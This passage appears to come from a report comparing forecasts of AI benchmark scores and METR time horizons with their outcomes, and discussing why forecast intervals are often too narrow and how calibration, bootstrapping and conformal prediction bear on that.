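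The reply to Naam's objection is that METR and the companies measure different tasks. METR's tasks are self-contained, have clear instructions and are scored automatically. METR describes them as much cleaner than most paid work and warns that an eight-hour time horizon does not mean AI can do eight hours of a professional's job. In its follow-up research, agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when a program checked it.

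The human times also differ. METR times people who are new to the project, like a freelancer or a recent hire. Kwa and colleagues found that, on tasks from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. At that ratio, 27 contractor hours correspond to 1.5 to 5.4 maintainer hours, a range that includes OpenAI's two to three hours. If OpenAI's estimates refer to staff who already know the project, this difference alone could explain the gap at the 50% level, though METR's comparison covered only a few tasks.

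Impossible tasks may also contribute to the gap at 80%. An agent cannot complete some real tasks, for instance because it lacks access to a system it needs. If 15% of tasks are impossible, the agent must complete 94% of the others to succeed at 80% overall. With the slope from METR's original suite, this would shorten the 80% time horizon from about a fifth to a twenty-fifth of the 50% time horizon for the feasible tasks. Impossible tasks, which Naam's critics also raised, matter much less for a 50% time horizon.

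METR's November update also included tasks that are harder to score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that performance on hard-to-score tasks was also improving, but a 27-hour time horizon on checkable software tasks does not apply to the hard-to-score ones.

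## Human probability forecasts of benchmark scores

Most of the forecasts examined so far came from fitted curves, and the few with intervals made little allowance for a change in the trend. People who forecast by judgement can allow for such a change. They also often give a probability for each range of scores, so readers can check their stated uncertainty as well as their central estimate.

### Steinhardt's contests on MATH and MMLU

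In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two were MMLU and MATH, a set of competition problems that his group had published. The others tested video recognition and recognition of images altered to fool the model. Steinhardt recruited 60 to 70 forecasters through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities, and offered $5,000 in prizes per benchmark.

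The table shows the forecasts for June 2022, about ten months ahead. As before, a negative error means the forecast was too low.

| Benchmark | Central forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | −37.6 pp |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | −10.4 pp |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% | −2.3 pp |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% | +3.8 pp |

The results on MATH and MMLU were both above the forecasters' 90% intervals. If the four outcomes were independent, two or more would fall outside calibrated 90% intervals only about 5% of the time. The forecast timing was also far off, since the central forecast for MATH did not pass 50% until 2025, three years after a model did.

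The size of the error on MATH was partly due to chance. The best score was about 7% until Google published Minerva, a model with extra training on mathematical text, on the day the question closed. If Google had waited one more day, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. But the forecasters would still have been badly wrong about June 2023, when they expected a best score of 21% and the actual best was 69.6%.

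A fitted curve would probably have failed too, because scores near 7% lie on the flat lower end of the sigmoid. Low prizes and the Hypermind website's limit on how wide a forecast could be cannot fully explain the miss. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, about $2,500 for a forecast without that limit, and Minerva's score was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

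The second round went better for some forecasters. In July 2022, Steinhardt published his probability distributions for benchmark scores in June 2023, and *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compared them with the outcomes. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a lower score. The MMLU result, 86.4%, fell at the 66th percentile. He judged that Metaculus, a public website that combines its users' forecasts, had done slightly better than he had.

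Hypermind's forecasters did better than before on MATH, where the result fell within their range, but the MMLU result was again far above their distribution. Their central estimate for MMLU was 72.5% when Steinhardt made his forecast. He pointed out that combining two published methods should already give about 74%, so they were predicting a lower score for the following summer than was probably possible with existing techniques.

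Two outcomes per forecaster are too few to establish calibration. The MATH question had also become easier in one respect, because the starting score was now about 50% and forecasters could see much more of the curve. Forecasters who had taken the surprise of 2022 into account improved most clearly.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held a larger tournament in 2022. Its 169 participants were experts on particular risks and superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events in general. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the 38 of 172 questions that had known outcomes. The table shows the probabilities that the two groups gave to the AI results. QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long texts.

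| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score in 2024 | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score in 2024 | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the first three rows show the chance of a score at least as high as the actual one, calibrated forecasters should average about 50% over many questions. The experts averaged 30% on these three, which could be bad luck. The superforecasters averaged 12%, which is harder to attribute to luck, although three related benchmarks are a small sample.

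Some of the superforecasters' error came from missing recent news. In the tournament's first stage, they put the 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 at 55%, barely above what Minerva had just scored. Steinhardt attributes this to their failure to predict Minerva, and notes that the experts may have done better only because they heard of it in time. The superforecasters raised their forecasts in the second stage, but the forecasts were still too low.

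Across all 38 questions, individual participants did not beat a forecast of no change or a simple extrapolation of the trend. Many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or rare events that did not occur, where a forecast of no change is hard to beat, so this result does not show that "no change" was a good forecast for AI benchmarks. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but the Forecasting Research Institute found no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation.

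The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Their low forecasts for AI therefore do not seem to reflect general pessimism about new technology.

### The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the institute began surveying a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from each person's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between people. The panel's median therefore does not show the wide spread of opinion.

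In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached 33% by the time the institute published the survey's results.

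That looks like an error of about five years. The forecast was clearly too low, but the size of the miss is uncertain because the measurement was coarse. A reader of the results commented that the set then had only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five of them. A model with a true success rate of 20% would solve five or more about one time in six.

The panel also forecast METR's 80% time horizon. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a starting value of 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added a preview of Claude Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

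A rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between April and December implies a doubling about every seven months. The experts' median therefore matched METR's long-run trend almost exactly, although METR had reported in January that growth since 2024 was much faster. Fitting a line to the recent models would have given a higher forecast.

Todd (2026), one of the panellists, reports his own forecasts for FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred very hard mathematics problems, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He predicted a best score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, and most panellists predicted lower scores. The best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

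The panel's median expert also gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds, its arrival 14 years before the deadline suggests that the experts' dates were much too late, although a 60% forecast of something that happens is not in itself a failure. Todd had put the chance of such a result by December 2027 at 7%.

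These early results exaggerate the panel's tendency to guess low. A forecast for December 2026 can be proved too low as early as May, if the best score has already passed it, but a forecast that was too high can be scored only when the year ends. The balance between low and high forecasts may shift once all the questions for 2026 have closed.

### The AI Digest survey for the end of 2025

A survey with a common deadline avoids that problem. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, AI Digest, a website that follows AI progress, collected forecasts for 31 December 2025 from 421 people. It recruited them mainly through social media and its newsletter. Nearly three quarters said they had some experience in AI, mostly five years or less, and half expected machines that outperform people at every task by 2030.

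The five benchmarks were the three that Pimpale and colleagues forecast, plus FrontierMath and OSWorld. OSWorld has more than 350 everyday computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document. The table compares the survey's median with the statistical forecast, using the high-elicitation version where there was one.

| Benchmark | Survey median | Survey error | Error of the statistical forecast |
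|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | +7 pp | +6 pp |
| Cybench | 62% | −20 pp | −16 pp |
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | −0.03 | −0.40 |
| OSWorld | 60% | −13 pp | None |
| FrontierMath | 40% | −1 pp | None |

On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the survey's mean absolute error was 10 percentage points. The survey did about as well as the fitted curve on SWE-bench Verified, slightly worse on Cybench and far better on RE-Bench. The RE-Bench comparison favours the survey somewhat because the curve was a low-elicitation forecast, but this difference in elicitation probably accounts for only part of the curve's error.

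The best OSWorld score at the end of 2025 was 72.6%, up from 24.5% when the survey began, so the median respondent predicted about three quarters of the gain. Epoch AI first recorded the result as 66.3%, and its later correction doubled the median forecast's error. Scores from different months are not strictly comparable, because the benchmark's maintainers altered most of the tasks in July 2025 and about 10% of the tasks depend on live web data.

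#### How o3 blurred the results

The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, very close to the result of 40.7%, but this accuracy was partly accidental. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best reported score jumped from 2% to about 24%. Epoch AI found that the median forecast was around 30 points too low before the announcement (roughly 10%) and around 10 points too high after it (roughly 50%). The combined median fell near the result because of how many people responded in each period, and different numbers would have moved it.

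The later group may also have overshot because the 24% came from OpenAI's own test, while Epoch AI ran the tests that resolved the question. Epoch AI's best score for o3 was 18.7%, so respondents who extrapolated from 24% started too high relative to Epoch AI's results.

The starting scores shown to respondents changed in other ways during the survey. On SWE-bench Verified, some people reasoned from 55% and others from o3's 72%, which the survey's rules excluded. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) acknowledges that respondents saw a Cybench record of 35% instead of o1's 45%. A respondent who expected a 27-point gain would have forecast 62%, the survey's median, when starting from 35%, and 72% when starting from 45%. The wrong starting score could therefore explain up to half of the 20-point error.

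The survey is hard to compare fairly with the statistical forecast by Pimpale and colleagues, who fitted one fixed set of scores that did not include o3. The survey's median combines forecasts from people who had seen o3's results with forecasts from people who had not.

#### Intervals and risk ratings

Respondents could also add 80% intervals, and between 127 and 149 people gave valid ones for each benchmark. The result fell within 87% of the intervals on both RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, 86% on OSWorld, 77% on FrontierMath and 70% on Cybench. Over all five benchmarks, the figure was 81%, very close to the intended 80%.

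That is a much better record than Hypermind's in 2022, but the 684 intervals cover only five outcomes, so they are not independent tests. A higher score on one benchmark would have turned dozens of hits into misses. The people who chose to give intervals may also have been better forecasters than the rest. On another question, about the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, only 58% of the 80% intervals contained the result. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion.

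The survey also asked about OpenAI's risk ratings for its own models. Respondents gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from medium to high. AI Digest at first thought the question impossible to settle, because OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025. Epoch AI later counted the increase as having happened, and found that many respondents had not expected models to give real help to non-experts. Such forecasts are closer to what a safety team needs than forecasts of benchmark scores, but it is harder to agree on whether they came true.

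### Misses in both directions

Most of these errors were underestimates, but forecasters who expected very fast progress have also been wrong. An analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus in 2021, cited in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023), found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasts were biased towards faster progress.

In early 2026, the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027* scored its predictions for 2025 by comparing the pace of actual progress with the scenario's. Progress on the quantitative predictions was roughly 65% as fast as in the scenario, a rate at which a year of the scenario's progress would take about 18 months. The group calculated this figure by averaging over categories. Averaging over the individual predictions gave 75%, mainly because seven of the 15 concerned computing power.

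Later evidence suggested that AI progress was closer to the scenario's pace. In 2026 the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, wrote that over the previous three to five months AI had improved at programming faster than it had expected. Todd cites a later estimate from the group that progress was at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. He also notes that the scenario described the course the group thought most likely, which was faster than its median forecast, so the group expected actual progress to be somewhat slower.

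In January, Ajeya Cotra made ten predictions for 2026 in addition to the forecast of METR's time horizon discussed earlier. In each of five areas, she named a task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one that she gave a 20% chance. She scored the predictions on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), on 13 August, with help from AI models.

| Area | Task with an 80% chance | Task with a 20% chance |
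|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old: done | Match a top player after 50 hours of a new card game: not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party: unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests: far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: close | Make a festival-quality short film: not done |
| Designing games | Make a passable two-hour visual novel: probably done | Make an excellent text game or visual novel: not done |
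| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad: done | Write a paper fit for a top journal: ambiguous |

Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted. Mathematics was well ahead, while logistics and video were roughly on schedule. In the ambiguous case, AI had reached the milestone in substance but not in its exact wording. It had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, but several people told her that it could not yet explain them well enough to write the paper.

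Her probabilities imply about five successes by the end of December, four from the easier tasks and one from the harder ones. By mid-August there were two clear successes and up to three doubtful ones, so the count alone would not show that she had been too cautious. Her estimate of the pace is therefore a judgement based on how early the successes came and how close the other tasks seemed. She had also chosen tasks that are easy to specify, which she notes tend to be easier for AI.

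Cotra's result does not contradict the score for *AI 2027*. Each percentage compares progress with a particular forecast, so neither shows whether progress was fast or slow. *AI 2027* predicted much more progress than Cotra did, and the two forecasts cover different periods and tasks.

### What judgement adds to a trend line

RE-Bench provides the strongest evidence for human judgement. The fitted curve was based on only eight models, and the median survey forecast was almost exactly right. Respondents with high forecasts argued that developers would work hard on such tasks and that reasoning models would be well suited to them. Pimpale and colleagues had given a similar warning about reasoning models without quantifying it, whereas the survey required respondents to give a number.

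A forecaster using judgement can also estimate the effect of each cause of progress separately, whereas a fitted curve combines them. For MATH, Steinhardt had listed possible sources of improvement in advance, such as larger models, more mathematical training data and better prompting, with a rough gain for each. Afterwards he attributed the 18-point rise to a bigger and better-trained model (11 points) and training on worked solutions (8 points), less 1 point for having less specialised data. He had foreseen most of the causes but forgotten that new models would be trained on more data as well as being larger. The breakdown is his own estimate, but it let him check his reasoning as well as his predicted score.

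On Cybench, reasoning about companies' motives made forecasts worse. Many respondents thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because it would bring scrutiny. Companies published them anyway, and the fitted curve, which did not include motives, was closer to the result.

People also make mistakes that a formula prevents. Some respondents predicted RE-Bench scores above 1.82, the estimated maximum. Todd writes that he had not fully appreciated that going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. On a sigmoid, both steps roughly double the odds of success, so someone who thinks in percentage points will underestimate future gains on a benchmark where scores are still low. This may help explain the poor forecasts for MATH in 2021 and LiveCodeBench Pro in 2025.

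Who makes the forecast seems to matter at least as much as the method. In January 2025, AI Digest's respondents gave a median forecast of 40% for the FrontierMath score at the end of that year. Seven months later, most members of the expert panel expected a score below 32% at the end of 2026. The panel had more recent data and was forecasting a later date, yet its forecasts were lower and much less accurate.

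A forecaster can combine the two approaches by starting from a trend on a suitable scale and adjusting it for a stated reason, as Cotra did in her January forecast of the time horizon. Stating the reason lets readers later check the trend and the adjustment separately.

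## How errors and intervals compare across the cases

The table brings the main cases together. A minus sign means that the forecast was too low.

| Case | Fitting set | Test set | Lead time | Error | Stated interval | Outcome inside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, loss | Models with at most 1/10,000 of its compute | GPT-4 | 10,000 times the compute | No figure published | None | – |
| Llama 3, ARC Challenge | Small runs and Llama 2 | The 405B model | 3,800 times the compute of the small runs | Slightly too low, no figure | None | – |
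| Delphi, loss | Small runs | One 25B model | 300 times the compute | Within 0.2% | None | – |
| Marin's 535B model, loss (Li and Liu) | Other training records and five early results | 14 later checkpoints | Up to 4 times the training so far | 0.022 on average | 90% | 14 of 14 |
| BIG-Bench and MMLU averages (Owen) | Models with less compute | Models with more | 10 times the compute | 6 pp on average | None | – |
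| BIG-Bench, single tasks (Ye and colleagues) | Smaller PaLM models and other families | The largest PaLM | About 9 times the compute | 27 pp (RMSE) | None | – |
| Seven tasks (Ruan and colleagues) | 47 models up to Llama-2 7B | 20 later models | Up to 450 times the compute | 5 to 11 pp (RMSE) | None | – |
| Upper score limits (Zhang and colleagues) | Open-weight models of one period | Those of the next quarter | About 3 months | Measured only as coverage | 98% upper limit | 95% of models on MATH Level 5, over 99% on four benchmarks |
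| Agent benchmarks, fitted curves | Models up to early 2025 | Best results, end of 2025 | About a year | +6 pp on SWE-bench Verified, −16 pp on Cybench, −0.40 on RE-Bench | 95%, for three dates | 2 of 3 |
| METR's seven-month trend | 13 frontier models up to early 2025 | Best public model, November 2026 | 20 months | 3.7 times too low | 95%, for the doubling time | No |
| Hypermind forecasters | Judgement, August 2021 | Best scores, June 2022 | 10 months | −38 pp on MATH, −10 pp on MMLU, −2 and +4 pp on two vision tests | 90% | 2 of 4 |
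| AI Digest survey | Judgement, around January 2025 | Best results, end of 2025 | About a year | 10 pp on average over four benchmarks | 80%, one per person | 81% of 684 |
| Record time horizon (*I underestimated AI capabilities again*) | Judgement, January 2026 | Best public model, November 2026 | 10 months | 24 hours against 27 | 60%, from 15 to 40 hours | Yes, so far |

Six of the 13 cases had no interval at all, including the developers' forecasts for GPT-4 and Llama 3.

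### Patterns in the errors

Averages over many tasks were easier to forecast than single tasks. If errors follow a normal distribution, Owen's mean absolute error of 6 pp corresponds to an RMSE of only about 7.5 pp, so the different error measures explain little of the gap between Owen's error and the 27 pp error for the largest PaLM. Ruan and colleagues reduced the error on single tasks to between 5 and 11 pp, but only by using each new model's scores on other benchmarks.

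Forecast errors were larger on mathematics than on tests of knowledge. The Hypermind forecasters missed by almost four times as much on MATH as on MMLU, and the score limits were too low on MATH Level 5 but held on MMLU-Pro. One likely reason is that post-training raises mathematics scores much more than knowledge scores, as Zhang and colleagues found, and a formula based on pre-training compute has no term for improvements in post-training. However, a small error on a knowledge test may only mean that scores changed little.

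Forecast errors varied across agent tasks. The same method produced forecasts that were slightly too high on SWE-bench Verified, where developers had already put years of effort into their agents, and much too low on Cybench, where few developers had made such an effort.

The table shows no simple relationship between error and lead time, because the tasks differ too much. The MATH forecast missed by 38 pp after ten months, while the SWE-bench forecast missed by 6 pp after about a year. The effect of lead time is clearer within a single method. If a forecaster assumes that time horizons double every seven months when they really double every four, the forecast is 1.6 times too low after six months and 4.4 times too low after 20. A backtest with a short lead time would therefore make the error look minor.

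Hypermind's forecasters and AI Digest's respondents together forecast nine benchmark results, and their central estimates were too low for seven. That count alone is weak evidence of bias, since nine independent, unbiased forecasts would include at least seven underestimates about 9% of the time. The sizes of the errors are stronger evidence, because the largest overestimate was 7 pp, while the largest underestimates were 38, 20 and 13 pp.

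### Errors that do not convert

An error of 0.2% in loss has no fixed equivalent in percentage points of a benchmark score. Coverage reflects how many models fell outside an interval, but not how far outside they fell. Some forecasts are only for the best model at a given date, while others include both strong and weak models.

Lead times are just as hard to compare. Costa cites an Epoch AI estimate that the training compute of notable models doubles about every six months. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months, and OpenAI's 10,000-fold extrapolation corresponds to more than six years. But OpenAI kept its methods largely fixed between the small models and GPT-4, so the forecast was not tested against six years of new methods.

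Five of the forecasts fit on a common scale, the number of months until a milestone. The last column of the next table shows the percentage by which each forecast reduces the error from assuming no change, measured on the forecast's target date. This is 100% for a perfect forecast and 0% for one that is no better than assuming no change. For the time horizon, the calculation uses the number of doublings.

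| Milestone | Predicted wait | Actual wait | Share of the "no change" error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on MATH | 46 months | 10 months | 13% |
| A score of 1 on RE-Bench | 22 months | 9 months | 35% |
| 90% on Cybench | 22 months | 12 months | 66% |
| A time horizon of 27 hours | 33 months | 20 months | 60% |
| 90% on SWE-bench Verified | 13 months | 14 months | 68% |

Every forecast was more accurate than predicting "no change", but four of the five milestones arrived in a fifth to three fifths of the predicted time. The SWE-bench figure of 68% falls to about a third if the starting score includes OpenAI's o3. The table also overrepresents early arrivals, because the actual wait for a milestone is unknown until someone reaches it. The scenario *AI 2027* erred in the other direction, predicting faster progress in 2025 than occurred.

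### Why stated intervals are often too narrow

A common mistake is to treat a confidence interval for the fitted line as if it covered a new model. Suppose a forecaster fits a straight line to n models that scatter around it with standard deviation s. At a date x, the standard errors are:

for the line: s × √(1/n + (x − x̄)²/S)

for a new model: s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)²/S)

Here x̄ is the average release date in the fit, and S is the sum of the squared distances from it. The extra 1 accounts for the new model's own scatter. In an invented example, if 13 models were released evenly over six years and the forecast is for 20 months after the last release, the two square roots are about 0.75 and 1.25. The interval for a new model should therefore be about two thirds wider than the interval for the line.

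Bootstrapping does not avoid this mistake. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), a study of formulas that predict loss, explains that a bootstrap interval shrinks as the data grow, even if the formula is wrong in a way that shifts every prediction.

METR's interval for the doubling time implied a time horizon of between 6 and 13 hours in November 2026. Widening it by two thirds, as in the example, would raise the upper end only to about 18 hours. The actual time horizon was 27 hours, so ordinary scatter was probably not the main problem.

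Some researchers build both kinds of uncertainty into their intervals. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that repeatedly draws values for the curve's parameters and for the unobserved ability of a model family. For example, a forecaster could use this method to give a range for a larger Qwen 2 model's MMLU score, based on results from smaller ones.

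#### Models that are not independent

Bootstrapping usually treats each model as a separate piece of evidence, but models from one developer share data, methods and staff. If n models fall into groups of m, and errors within a group have a correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information about an average as this number of independent models:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Thirty models in groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, provide as much information as ten independent models. An interval calculated as if all 30 were independent is too narrow by a factor of √3, or about 1.7.

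Measurements can share errors too. In Costa's audit, 52 of the 71 main quantitative results came from METR's time-horizon programme. By a standard index of concentration, the 71 results were less diverse than if they had been split evenly between two sources. Costa points out that the 52 measurements are not independent replications, because they share one set of tasks and one scoring process.

Resampling whole groups reduces the problem. To compute an interval for each model's time horizon, METR resamples families of related tasks, then tasks within a family, then attempts at a task. It also weights each task by the inverse square root of its family's size, so nine similar tasks count as much as three unrelated ones. A forecaster could resample developers in the same way. But METR runs the procedure separately for each model, so the intervals do not measure how far errors are shared between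 models.

#### One curve where several would fit

An interval calculated from one type of curve assumes that this type is right. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, an online re-analysis of METR's results, compares four types that fit the data about equally well. The table shows when three of them reach a time horizon of one month of work. The fourth levels off and almost never reaches that horizon.

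| Growth in ability | Central date | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 |
| Accelerating (quadratic) | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 |
| Flexible (power law) | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 |

The interval for steady growth is 14 months wide. A range covering all three intervals is 26 months wide and still leaves out the curve that levels off. For a time horizon of 125 years, steady growth gives an interval of 28 months, and the central date for quadratic growth falls a year and a half before that interval begins. The analyst also tried a curve that rises to infinity on a fixed date. The data barely changed the assumption about that date, so a forecast from this curve would mostly reflect that assumption.

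A rigid curve shape also affects the estimates for individual models. METR fits each model's results with a two-parameter curve, so the model's 50% and 80% time horizons cannot move independently. Better results on the hardest tasks can therefore lower a model's 80% time horizon, as METR (2026) acknowledges in a note on the measure's limitations.

#### Changes that the data do not contain

Resampling can only draw on past models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combined many benchmarks into one capability score and extrapolated it from a cutoff in October 2024. Every model that raised the frontier after that date was a reasoning model. A forecaster who resampled the earlier frontier 10,000 times would have drawn almost no reasoning models.

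The same problem applies to a slowdown. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay written after METR's update of January 2026, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a sizable share of training compute. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months in November 2026 still amounts to about tenfold a year, so growth had not yet slowed. If growth does slow, an interval fitted only to the fast years will be too high.

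A forecaster can allow for changes in the pace of progress by using more than one past rate. The range between METR's slower and faster trends from March 2025 contained the result for November 2026, while the interval around the single long-run trend did not.

#### Errors in the outcome

A forecast of a measured score must also allow for errors in the measurement. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reports that the upper end of the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 4.4 times the central estimate with the old task suite and 2.3 times with the new one. Suppose a forecaster is 95% confident of predicting a model's true time horizon to within a factor of 2, and METR can measure it to within a factor of 2.3. If the two errors are independent, the 95% interval for the published figure should run from about a third of the forecast to about three times the forecast.

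METR's interval also leaves out errors in the human completion times. The re-analysis does the same, and the analyst warns that all its intervals are too narrow as a result. In the discussion below the re-analysis, a statistician who works with METR recalled hearing that, for some tasks with both an estimated and a measured time, only about 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time.

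The choice of definition can matter more than either source of error. METR estimated an 80% time horizon of 42 minutes for one recent model, probably Claude Opus 4.5. The re-analysis gave about 110 minutes for tasks of average difficulty for their length, but only 5 minutes for tasks picked at random, because the hardest ones lower the success rate. Members of METR's team replied that their method was closer to the second definition, and the statistician's model gave results about twice as high as METR's. A forecast of exactly 42 minutes could therefore look far too high or far too low, depending on the definition.

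Faulty questions cause similar trouble. According to Epoch AI, 43% of the problems in the first three tiers of FrontierMath's first version had errors. If models could earn no credit on those problems, their highest possible score was 57%. If the best score at the end of 2025, about 40%, came from that version, the model solved about 70% of the sound problems, and more than half of the later rise to 94% came from correcting the test.

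Researchers can estimate such changes of scale by testing enough of the same models on both versions. Costa calculates that detecting a 10% difference in scale between METR's two task suites would take about 31 models, but he had only seven.

### How many outcomes a test of calibration needs

One of the three 95% intervals in the agent forecasts missed the actual result. If the intervals are independent, the probability of exactly one miss is 14% if their true coverage is 95% and 38% if it is 80%. The result therefore favours 80% coverage by less than three to one, which would hardly change the mind of someone who had good reason to trust the method.

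A fair test should rarely fail a good forecaster but usually catch a bad one. The threshold in the next table is the smallest number of misses that a calibrated forecaster would reach no more than 5% of the time.

| Independent outcomes | Misses needed to reject 95% coverage | Chance of wrongly rejecting true 95% coverage | Chance of detecting true 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.7% | 10% |
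| 10 | 3 | 1.2% | 32% |
| 27 | 4 | 4.4% | 82% |
| 38 | 5 | 4.0% | 90% |

A backtest needs 27 independent outcomes to have at least an 80% chance of detecting that "95%" intervals cover only 80% of outcomes. Telling 95% coverage from 90% would take about 150. A forecaster who passed the test with 27 outcomes could still have a true coverage somewhat below 95%.

A yearly survey of five benchmarks would need between five and six years to collect 27 outcomes. If the outcomes are correlated, as they are when one new training method raises several scores, it would need much longer to collect as much information as 27 independent outcomes provide. With a correlation of 0.5 between results from the same year, the five benchmarks provide less information than two independent ones, and the survey would need about 16 years.

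Small samples can reveal severe overconfidence much sooner than they can establish calibration. The agent forecasts and Hypermind's first round together provided seven 90% or 95% intervals for benchmark scores and dates. Calibrated intervals would produce about half a miss on average, but three of the seven missed. If the outcomes were independent, calibrated intervals would miss that often only about 1% of the time. Shared causes make the true probability higher. The finding also shouldn't be extended to every forecaster, since the 80% intervals in AI Digest's survey held up well.

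### Ways to get better intervals

Researchers can collect more outcomes from the same history by repeating a forecast from successive cutoff dates. They fit the curve to everything available in January 2023, predict January 2024, move both dates forward by a month and repeat. By November 2026, this gives 35 forecasts with a lead time of 12 months. Repeating the forecast also shows how the error varies with lead time, which a single holdout cannot show. But neighbouring forecasts share most of their data and almost all of the year they predict. The 35 forecasts cover only three separate years, so they amount to far fewer than the 27 independent outcomes in the table.

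Repeated backtests should also use the data as they stood at each cutoff. *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1* notes that METR's change of tasks raised the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. The change affected other models' figures much more. A backtest that uses the revised figures gives the forecaster information that nobody had at the time. Costa therefore recommends freezing the backtest's procedure in advance and rescoring its intervals after any change in the measurement.

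Preregistration does not widen an interval that is too narrow, and the formulas that Ruan and colleagues preregistered had no prediction intervals. A useful preregistration would include an interval and specify what happens if the benchmark changes or a developer runs only part of it.

Comparing a complicated method with a naive baseline shows whether the method is worth using. For time horizons, METR's long-run trend is a good baseline because it assumes only that the past growth rate will continue. Cotra's January forecast, which adjusted that trend upwards, was closer to METR's November figure than the trend was, although this is one outcome on a changed set of tasks.

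#### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past errors, rather than assumptions about the curve, to set the width of the next interval. The forecaster makes predictions for cases that the fit did not include and sorts the errors by size. With n past errors, an interval with coverage 1 − α extends on each side of the prediction by the k-th smallest error, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

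Suppose nine past forecasts missed by 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 11 and 16 pp, and the new forecast is 70%. An 80% interval uses the eighth-smallest error, 11 pp, so it runs from 59% to 81%. A 90% interval uses the ninth, 16 pp, and runs from 54% to 86%. A 95% interval would use the tenth, but there are only nine errors. The method needs at least 19 past errors to give a finite 95% interval, more than most forecasters of frontier models have.

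The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the new error is equally likely to have any rank among all the errors. The guarantee can hold even if the curve is wrong. If the curve always misses by about 10 pp, the past errors will be about that large and the interval will be wide enough.

*Practical Scaling Laws* collects errors from simulated extrapolations, because errors from inside the range of the data would be too small for an extrapolation. The researchers sort the training runs by compute, for example, fit a formula to the lowest 40% and record its errors on the rest. They repeat this, moving the cut up by five percentage points each time, until it reaches 85%. In a test on seven runs with 1.7 to 5.4 times the compute of the largest run in the fit, two formulas gave narrow intervals and predictions close to the actual losses. The Chinchilla law predicted losses that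 were too high and gave a wider interval. The largest runs contribute an error at every cut, so the errors are not independent and the formal guarantee does not strictly apply.

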